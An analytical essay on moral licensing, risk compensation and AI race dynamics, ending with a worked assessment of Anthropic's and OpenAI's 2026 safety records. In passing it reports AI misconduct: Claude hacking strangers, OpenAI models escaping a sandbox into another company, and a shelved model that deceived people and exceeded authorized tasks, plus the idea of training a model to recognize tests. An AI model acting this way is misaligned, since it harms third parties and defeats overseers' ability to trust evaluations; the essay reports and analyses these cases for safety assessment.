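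If these conditions hold, a company that gave up revenue to delay a dangerous model would be more likely to delay the next one, and a company that merely issued a statement would be less likely to. Managers would also do better to treat safety as a standing duty than to congratulate everybody on reaching the year's target. But the conditions come largely from the same small studies that replicated so badly, and Donnelly and colleagues say the conditions are not well understood. They give a company little more than a reason to be careful about how it celebrates.

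A good deed can come before a bad one without causing it, because the person may already have planned the bad one. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) describes three experiments in which people who expected to do something that might look racist, such as declining to hire a black applicant, first tried to establish that they weren't racist. A company that announces a safety grant a week before a risky release may be doing the same, in which case cancelling the grant wouldn't have stopped the release.

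### Evidence from companies

A company's managers and employees can feel virtuous, even though the company itself can't. The best-known study of licensing among large firms is Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong's *License to Ill* (2013), which examined 49 Fortune 500 companies. Companies that had done more for society in earlier years later behaved worse toward the people their business affected. The link was stronger at companies whose chief executive made a public display of being moral.

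The second result makes licensing more plausible, because the link appears where we would expect it under the theory. But other causes could produce the same pattern. A large, famous company has the money for generous programmes and attracts the journalists who uncover scandals. A company that expects its business to cause trouble may build goodwill beforehand, as Merritt and colleagues' participants did. A chief executive who talks constantly about ethics may also attract closer scrutiny, which exposes more of the company's misconduct.

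Ormiston and Wong looked at good conduct first and bad conduct later, so the companies can't have been atoning for the misconduct the study measured. A third factor could still have caused both. The sample is also small. With 49 companies, if the measured correlation is 0.3, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.54. A more convincing study would follow companies whose good deeds changed for reasons unrelated to their plans, such as a new law that required some to spend more on safety and exempted others just below a size limit.

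The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni avoided these problems by acting as the employer. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), they hired more than 3,000 workers for a short online job and told only some of them that the employer supported a charity. When workers knew about the charity, 20% more of them shirked their main duty. Because List and Momeni controlled who knew, differences between generous and ungenerous firms can't explain the result. The workers also believed they were doing an ordinary job, which makes the finding more relevant to companies than most laboratory experiments.

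In that experiment, workers cheated after their employer did a good deed, so the credit, if that is what it was, passed from an organization to people who had done little to earn it. The same could happen in an AI company, where an engineer who has never worked on safety might feel that a shortcut matters less because the safety team is so good. But List and Momeni's workers cheated their employer, not the public, and they had no career at stake. The experiment shows that an employer's good deeds can affect staff conduct, but not how a board would behave after funding a safety team.

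### How observers weigh good against bad

If licensing depends on reputation, its strength depends partly on how forgiving observers are. In *Principles of moral accounting*, Johnson and Ahn ran nine studies of how people judge someone who has done both good and harm. In a typical story, Riley uses five pounds of plastic in a week, then gives $9 to an ocean charity, enough to clean up the same amount. Participants rated each character from −5 (very much blamed) to 5 (very much praised).

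In the first study, making up for the harm reduced the blame by 1.07 standard deviations. But the 82 participants included in the analysis still blamed the characters somewhat, although the good in the stories clearly equalled the harm. In the second study, some characters did twice as much good as harm. This improved their ratings by only another 0.25 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the first improvement, and participants still didn't praise them on average.

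Participants also put less blame on people who did harm and then made up for it than on people who did the same two things in reverse order, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Johnson and Ahn suggest that a later good deed looks like remorse, while an earlier one looks like a claim to be entitled to the harm. When the good deed came first, the stories gave it as the reason for the harm. Riley, for example, uses the plastic because last week's donation has offset it. Participants were therefore objecting to someone who had consulted a ledger before acting.

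In the fourth study, a good deed that directly undid the harm reduced blame by about 0.2 standard deviations more than a similar deed elsewhere. There was no clear difference between the similar deed and an unrelated one, such as volunteering at an election. So ordinary people only weakly share the philosopher Deigan's view that an offset should reduce the very same harm.

Johnson and Ahn argue that observers are mostly judging character. In the sixth study, which included a company that paid to offset its carbon emissions, participants' opinion of the actor's character predicted blame about seven times as strongly as their belief that the act broke a moral rule. This explains why doubling a good deed does little to reduce blame. One sincere effort to put things right is evidence of a decent character, and a second effort of the same size adds little to that evidence.

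For an AI company, this suggests that the first visible safety work does more for its reputation than anything that follows. A company that publishes a safety policy and hires a well-known researcher may gain much of the available public credit, and then tripling the team's computing power may add hardly any more. The public would then be rewarding companies for having a safety programme, whether or not it is large enough.

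Johnson and Ahn didn't test that conclusion directly. Their characters always made up for at least the full harm, so the studies don't show how people would judge someone who picked up a tenth of their litter. Johnson and Ahn point out that observers may be quite sensitive to differences in amount below an obvious target. In an earlier experiment they cite, people thought much better of someone who gave a suggested $10 than of someone who gave nothing, but no better of someone who gave $20 than of someone who gave $10.

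AI safety spending has no equivalent of a suggested donation. Readers who learn that Anthropic devoted at least 6% of its research computing to safety can't tell whether that covers most of the added risk or hardly any, so a small programme may well pass for an adequate one. Even a rough published estimate of how much safety work a given model needs would make a shortfall easier to see.

### Going faster because the brakes are better

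A company can also take more risks after improving safety without feeling that it has earned moral credit. Economists and traffic researchers call this risk compensation. A driver who notices that the brakes are better and wants to get home sooner may drive faster because driving fast has become less dangerous.

In a hypothetical example, a company releases two models a year, each carrying 2 points of risk, for a total of 4. A new safeguard halves the risk of each release, so the yearly total falls to 2. If the company responds to the safeguard by releasing three models a year, the total rises to 3, and half of the improvement is lost. At four releases a year, the public faces the original risk of 4 points, even though each model is safer.

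The result is worse if the company overestimates the safeguard. If the safeguard cuts the risk of each release by only a tenth, to 1.8 points, but the company believes the risk has halved and doubles its releases, the yearly total rises from 4 points to 7.2. Risk compensation depends on how much managers believe the risk has fallen, and nobody can yet measure the danger of a frontier model precisely enough to correct that belief.

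Taking more risk because safety has improved isn't necessarily wrong. A patient on an effective drug may reasonably take up a sport that used to be too dangerous, but the patient gets the enjoyment and also bears most of the risk. When an AI company responds to better safety by moving faster, its investors and customers get much of the benefit, while everyone bears the risk.

Competition can also lead people who feel no moral credit to act carelessly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger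 part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

In the model, once there are more than a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work: "Because other firms are racing." An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening whether or not one particular firm races, and would mean a loss of 100 for that firm. If there is no catastrophe, racing gives the firm a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 30. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 7.5 − 20 = −14 and dropping out is worth −20, so the firm races even though it would prefer that nobody did.

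This reasoning resembles the fence's point about other buyers, and it does not depend on good deeds. It also gives a firm a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone removes the pressure to cut safety. A chief executive who warns about AI, funds safety research and speeds up anyway could be rationalizing or responding sensibly to a bad situation.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results also complicate the advice to take resources away from AI companies. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It can also make AGI more dangerous, depending on the number of firms, but with few enough firms it can lower the risk because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should also lead its rivals to slow down. A visible safety programme that really binds the company could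 therefore improve conduct across the industry, which is the opposite of moral licensing.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Playing a game for a researcher is very different from sitting on a company's board, but a fixed appetite for risk can't explain why participants' choices changed with their position in the race.

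### Telling the explanations apart

None of these studies took place inside an AI company. Several frontier companies have weakened their safety commitments after years of well-publicized safety work, which is what licensing would lead one to expect. But competition also grew fiercer over those years, so the sequence is poor evidence for either explanation. Other events would separate them better:

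| Event | If licensing is at work | If risk compensation is at work | If competition is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company makes a large gift unrelated to AI | It takes more risks | No change | No change |
| A law makes every company install an effective safeguard | Little change, because obeying the law earns little credit | It speeds up | Little change, because rivals must do the same |
| A celebrated safeguard turns out not to work | Little change, because the company still made the effort | It slows down | No change |
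| A rival pulls ahead | No change | No change | It takes more risks |

All three could operate at once, and a real gift might coincide with a rival's new model. The table is most useful to someone who can see many decisions, such as an evaluator inside a company. The evaluator could record each time managers waived a test or shortened a review, then check whether they did so more often after the company announced a safety achievement. The evaluator would need to compare these periods with the weeks after other good news, because a successful product launch might also make people careless.

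An experiment would be more convincing. A company could write up several borderline release decisions and ask staff who review such cases to judge them. Half would first read a summary of the company's safety achievements, and the rest a neutral history of its offices. If licensing occurs, the first group should approve more of the risky releases. To reliably detect a rise in approvals from 50% to 60%, the company would need nearly 400 independent judgments in each group. That is more reviewers than most companies have, though several companies could pool their results. They could also ask some reviewers to defend their decisions before coworkers and let others answer anonymously. If Rotella and colleagues are right, the safety summary should have much effect only on the reviewers who had to defend their decisions.

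## A worked assessment of two companies' 2026 records

In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Both lists are specific, which makes them useful for testing a company's defence of its safety record. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and shelved a model in September, and applying the same tests to those decisions shows whether the tests are fair to another company.

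### Calvin's nine criticisms

Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode, a small nonprofit that worked on California's SB 53. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 he accused OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, of using intimidation to undermine that law, so it is hard to dismiss him as an OpenAI partisan.

The dispute began on 16 October 2026, when *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). On 19 October Calvin complained that Anthropic was still avoiding the central problem (Constantin, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, 2026). Amodei replied two days later.

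The first four items on Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz sets it out, concern speed: a team to design Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion of computing deals, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing to speed up AI research. Public records support the general picture. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) covered the chip plan in August. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's chip contracts at $800 billion, well above Calvin's figure. It also reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that the company estimates less than a third of this went to serving customers.

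Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it became the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin objected that the framework places no binding limits on the company's internal use of its own models.

The last three items concern what Anthropic told other people. It wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude hacked strangers, and later walked the letter back. After a White House accord on superintelligence, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The ninth is the draft bill.

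Amodei called the first four items ordinary business and pointed out that they predated his call for a slowdown. He defended the changes to Anthropic's rules as necessary for flexibility. He conceded that the company could have handled the last three items better and took responsibility for them.

By November Amodei had also moved away from the comment about second place. In a footnote to his essay on pacing, he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could slow down and keep some of its influence.

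Mowshowitz took Amodei to be arguing that the right number of mistakes is not zero. That is true of any company that acts quickly, but the three mistakes Amodei conceded all favoured Anthropic. The letter played down a model's misbehaviour, the comment justified staying ahead, and the bill would have limited the government's power over AI companies. Random mistakes should sometimes go against the company's interests. But Calvin had no reason to include mistakes like that, so his list can't show that Anthropic's errors are biased. To judge that, a reader would need to compare all of Anthropic's statements to Congress over the year.

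### Amodei's nine decisions

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's costly, pro-safety decisions of the past year "far outweigh the list you've made". The table follows Mowshowitz's summary of the nine decisions. Outsiders didn't see Anthropic's deliberations, so the entries in the column on what would have happened anyway are judgments.

| Decision | Kind of claim | Cost to Anthropic | Likely anyway? | Risk it lowers | What outsiders can check |
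|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Comparison | Political risk while AI regulation was unpopular | The law, perhaps; Anthropic's support, less likely | Catastrophic risks from all large developers, through disclosure | Public positions and the law's text, but not private lobbying |
| Strict biology restrictions | Mitigation | Lost business and annoyed biologists | Some restrictions, but probably not such strict ones | Biological weapons | How the models answer test requests |
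| Delaying general release of Mythos | Mitigation | Part of a lead of several months | Partly | Cyberattacks | Release dates, but not the size of the lead |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on regulation | Comparison | Small, unless it hardened political opposition | Probably not | Whatever risks new laws would cover | Whether later lobbying matches the essay |
| Refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use | Character | A contract, and designation as a supply chain risk | Probably not | Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | The government's response, but not everything in the talks |
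| Supporting export controls | Comparison | Hard to estimate | Perhaps, because controls also slow Chinese rivals | Dangerous AI in the hands of authoritarian states | Public statements |
| Refusing sales to Chinese-controlled companies | Mitigation | Lost sales | Unclear | Misuse by a hostile state | The rule, but not the lost sales |
| Publishing detailed reports on models and their risks | Mitigation, indirectly | Staff time and public criticism | Partly, because SB 53 requires some disclosure | None directly | The reports themselves |
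| Creating the Public Benefit Fund | Offset | 5% of the company's shares | Probably not | Hardship from lost jobs | Securities filings |

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice is its clash with the Pentagon, which designated the company a supply chain risk (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). A company that cared only about revenue would have tried hard to avoid that. But Anthropic's refusal does little to keep people in control of advanced AI, because it limits what one customer may do with the models.

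Support for export controls is much weaker evidence of sacrifice. Keeping advanced chips out of China may be good policy, but it also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls, which suggests an American company may see some advantage in opposing them.

Much of the list concerns misuse rather than loss of control. By Amodei's own account, the biology restrictions guard against weapons, and Anthropic delayed Mythos to put stronger protection against hacking in place. The rule on Chinese-controlled companies also limits who can use the models. SB 53 and the published reports relate to loss of control too, but mostly by making information public. None of the nine items directly reduces the chance that people will lose control of Anthropic's next model, which is the danger that most concerns the company's critics on self-improving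 AI.

Embedded evaluators would have been a more relevant entry, but Mowshowitz's summary of the nine doesn't include them. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators voluntarily and on its own.

### The Mythos delay

Amodei said Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyber misuse were ready. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners using the models to defend computer systems. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

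The dates alone show that Anthropic held back a valuable product for about four months. How much the company gave up is less certain, because only Anthropic knows how far ahead it was and how many customers it would have won.

It is also unclear how voluntary the choice was. Any company that sold a powerful hacking tool without safeguards would have expected lawsuits and angry regulators. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, describes the White House deciding who gets access to dangerous AI capabilities, and such pressure may have affected the timing. Mowshowitz thinks legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several of the nine cases, partly in ways the public can't see. A forced delay protects people just as well as a voluntary one, but it is weaker evidence of the company's character.

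The delay doesn't prove that Anthropic's safeguards were good enough. According to Stan, the White House had shut down the company's flagship models by 16 June. Crilly (2026) reported in *Security expert* on 1 July that the government had lifted its export controls on Mythos and its sister model Fable after Anthropic added more safeguards. Either the safeguards that Anthropic had spent four months strengthening were still too weak, or the government overreacted. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to have a formal power to block models, called its handling of the case terrible and ad hoc, so the shutdown doesn't prove that the safeguards were bad.

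Crilly also reported that a security expert considered Anthropic's warnings about its own AI "pure hype". If so, the delay would have removed little danger and gained Anthropic a lot of publicity. The expert's view is hard to reconcile with the government's decision to restrict the models, though officials may have believed exaggerated warnings.

The main benefit of the delay is that it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. In October Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If no comparable model was available earlier, Anthropic's partners had Mythos for about eight months before a Chinese equivalent arrived. Ordinary customers didn't have it for the first four of those months. Anthropic deserves credit for the head start its partners got over those customers, but not for the slower progress of Chinese developers.

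Holding a model back from customers also doesn't stop its developer from using it. By August, Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research. Delaying general release addresses the danger that a customer will use the model to attack a hospital's computers, but not the danger that AI will speed up the building of more powerful AI inside the company. The Mythos delay therefore doesn't address Calvin's complaint about internal deployment, which is more serious than it may sound.

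### The biology restrictions

Amodei said that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. He said Anthropic has them because uplift trials, which test how much a model helps people carry out dangerous biological work, had produced concerning results, and because the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

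These restrictions are probably the best entry on the list. They reduce a risk that Anthropic's own models create, and they go beyond what customers want, since rivals can win business with looser ones. Every AI company has a selfish reason to avoid any connection with a biological attack, so some safeguards would exist anyway, and Anthropic earns credit for being stricter than that.

Outsiders can also test the restrictions without trusting the company. Suppose qualified testers try 300 varied ways of getting dangerous help and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the real rate for attempts of that kind is probably lower. The testers should also send harmless questions from working biologists, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test but be useless. Any such result is limited to the methods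 the testers tried, and a skilled attacker might think of others.

The restrictions reduce the total risk by less than they reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models. If a frustrated biologist can switch to a rival with looser safeguards, so can a would-be attacker. Suppose 100 attackers would have used Anthropic's models, the restrictions keep all of them from getting help there, and 60 find equally useful help elsewhere. Anthropic has then removed all of the danger from its own product but only 40% of the danger from those attackers. To claim more, it would have to show that rivals had adopted similar restrictions because of its example. Rivals' willingness to market themselves as less restrictive suggests that some of them haven't.

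### SB 53 and the leaked bill

Amodei wrote that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 at a politically perilous time and was not the reason the final law was weaker than it could have been. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who could qualify for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. This fits Amodei's statement that the law ended up weaker than Anthropic had asked for, but it doesn't show which provisions Anthropic fought for.

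The company also had a selfish reason to support the law. Its own safety framework had been public since 2023, so complying with a rule that required frameworks would take it less work than it would take companies that had none. Its support still deserves real credit, because that advantage was small compared with the political damage Amodei describes, and because a law covering every large developer can do more than one company's policy.

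The leaked bill puts some of that credit at risk, because a company can't take full credit for a state law while proposing a weaker national replacement. According to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing proposal in Congress, and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

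*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a defence from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He says the company has long wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard. He also says it will make clearer that states keep an important role, for instance in setting standards for independent evaluators. Some members of Congress won't vote for a safety law unless it limits regulation somewhere, so a bill with no concessions may never pass.

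The argument over blocking models is harder to settle. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, citing an independent evaluator's assessment in support. Cimino compared this with urgent action against chemical hazards and warned that governments could abuse the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He also objected that the government might depend on an evaluator the company had chosen.

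Mowshowitz has the better argument when a model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, provided the company gets a quick hearing after the block. Avoiding a disaster is worth a few days of lost sales. Cimino's worry about abuse would justify strict limits on how long a block could last without a judge's approval. Until Anthropic publishes a revised bill, it is sensible to credit its support for SB 53 and treat its record on federal law as unfinished.

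### The published reports

Amodei's list also includes the long reports that Anthropic publishes about its models. In his November essay, he argued that sharing detailed risk analyses would improve public oversight. The reports therefore lower risk only if somebody reads them and acts, or if the company finds and fixes a problem while writing them.

The reports gave METR the material for its criticism of Anthropic's case on misalignment. A company that cared only about its reputation would have published less, so the reports are decent evidence of good faith, even where they do little to establish safety.

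The value of these reports depends on how candidly the company interprets its own findings, which Calvin questioned when he raised the letter to Congress. A report can describe every incident accurately and still mislead readers about the cause. Outside evaluators who can examine the original records would guard against this better than longer reports would.

### What "far outweigh" can mean

The fairest reading of Amodei's reply is that he was answering a charge of bad faith, not claiming that nine good decisions cancel a risk to the public. Much of his wording supports this. He chose the decisions partly for their commercial cost, which is evidence about motives, and pointed out that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz also took Calvin's central question to be what kind of company Anthropic is.

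Other parts of the reply fit this reading less well. Amodei said the decisions had strong safety benefits as well as high costs, and he defended Anthropic's record under its overall strategy of making the industry safer. He linked to the same reply in his November essay while defending that strategy, so by then he was using the list to support more than his own sincerity.

The word "outweigh" makes sense if it refers to evidence of good faith, because each item can be measured on the same scale, by how much more likely a sincere company is to do it than an insincere one. Suppose a reader starts with even odds and thinks a sincere company would be twice as likely as an insincere one to make each of three of Amodei's decisions. If the three are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 1 in favour of sincerity. If two of Calvin's items are each twice as likely for an insincere company, the odds fall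 to 2 to 1. The chip team and the computing deals don't change the odds, because any company trying to stay at the frontier would want them.

The chips, the contracts and the automation of research may be ordinary business, but they are probably the largest debits on Calvin's list when the question is how much danger Anthropic adds. The deals came before Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that doesn't reduce the debits much, since the chips will keep arriving after it.

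Some of Anthropic's critics worry about this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Someone could agree with them and still believe that Amodei is sincere in everything he says.

Soares does question Amodei's good faith, but his complaint is about candour. He writes that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to the views of an employee who had resigned. Giving up revenue shows commitment but not candour, so the best reply to Soares is a direct answer to Cooper's question.

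Both lists also suffer from selection bias. Nolan reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees. A company of that size makes thousands of decisions a year, so a defender can easily find nine good ones and a critic nine bad ones. A fairer sample would include every major release, every change to a safety policy and every bill the company lobbied on during the year.

Amodei's reply therefore makes a reasonable case that Anthropic is sincere, and a much weaker one that it has made AI safer overall.

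Mowshowitz was pleased that Amodei had answered at length and accepted that the nine decisions were costly. He didn't consider any of them a nefarious scheme. But he called Anthropic a frustrating company and thought the verdict on it depended on how hard AI safety turns out to be. If careful operations and sincere concern are enough, Anthropic has some failings to fix and a good chance of fixing them. If the problems are much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever company leads. Readers can't learn which of these is true from a list of past decisions.

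### OpenAI's paused training and shelved model

OpenAI's two decisions fit the same columns:

| Decision | Kind of claim | Cost to OpenAI | Likely anyway? | Risk it lowers | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing some training for two weeks and holding back its largest run | Mitigation | Lost time on its next models | Partly, because its models had just broken into another company | Cyberattacks and loss of control | The announcement, but not what the chips were doing |
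| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Mitigation | Lost sales and the lost value of a nearly finished product | Partly, because customers want agents that follow instructions | Deception and loss of control | That the model stayed unreleased, but not its test results |

The training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and the test in which OpenAI couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber risk. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the work to meet "alignment, security and monitoring standards" for the capabilities it expected. The pause was partial, since as of 19 August OpenAI was still running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

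A training pause can do more to prevent loss of control than a delayed release, because a company can't misuse or lose control of a model it hasn't trained. OpenAI's decision therefore addresses a danger that most of Amodei's nine do not. It is weaker evidence of character, though, because OpenAI acted after an embarrassing accident, when customers, regulators and its own staff all expected a response. Anthropic held Mythos back for much longer, and Amodei's account mentions no comparable accident as the reason.

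The length of the pause is also a poor measure of how much risk it removed. Two weeks spent repairing a broken sandbox could prevent the next escape, but waiting two weeks and then resuming the same training in the same sandbox would only delay it. An independent team could repeat OpenAI's test attacks on its research systems and report whether the models still got out.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks they had authorized.

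This is a good example of a safety test changing a company's decision. Companies often publish worrying results and release the model anyway, but OpenAI gave up the release. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since few businesses would trust an agent that lies and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI therefore deserves less credit for its character, though the mitigation is just as effective.

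OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company deserves much more credit for shelving the previous model if Astra passed the tests that model failed than if OpenAI relaxed the tests or trained Astra to recognize them. Results from the same tests on both models, checked by an outside evaluator, would be strong evidence of which happened.

A defence of OpenAI based only on these two decisions would have the same flaw as Amodei's list. A critic's list would include Calvin's accusation about SB 53, OpenAI's retreat from export controls, its chip contracts and its research spending. The two decisions show that OpenAI can stop when a test goes badly, but neither they nor Anthropic's longer list shows which company is safer.

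### A checklist for a safety defence

The same questions serve an executive writing such a defence and a reader judging one:

1. **What is the accusation?** A charge of bad faith calls for evidence about motives. A charge that the company endangers the public calls for evidence about risk.
2. **Which claim does each item support?** Label it as an offset, mitigation, comparison or character claim, and remove any item that answers a different accusation.
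3. **What did it cost?** Give an amount or a length of time, and say whether the company later got it back.
4. **Would it have happened anyway?** Mention any law, customer, accident or government request that pushed the company the same way.
5. **Which risk did it lower, and by roughly how much?** Keep misuse by customers apart from loss of control, and the company's own risk apart from the industry's.
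6. **What can an outsider check?** Name the document, date or test, and admit what only the company can see.
7. **How did the writer choose the items?** Use a rule that would also have caught the bad decisions, such as every major release in the past year.
8. **Does the other column include ordinary business?** Computing deals and faster research may add more risk than any mistake.
9. **What does "outweigh" measure?** If the writer can't name the unit, a plainer sentence without the word will be more accurate.
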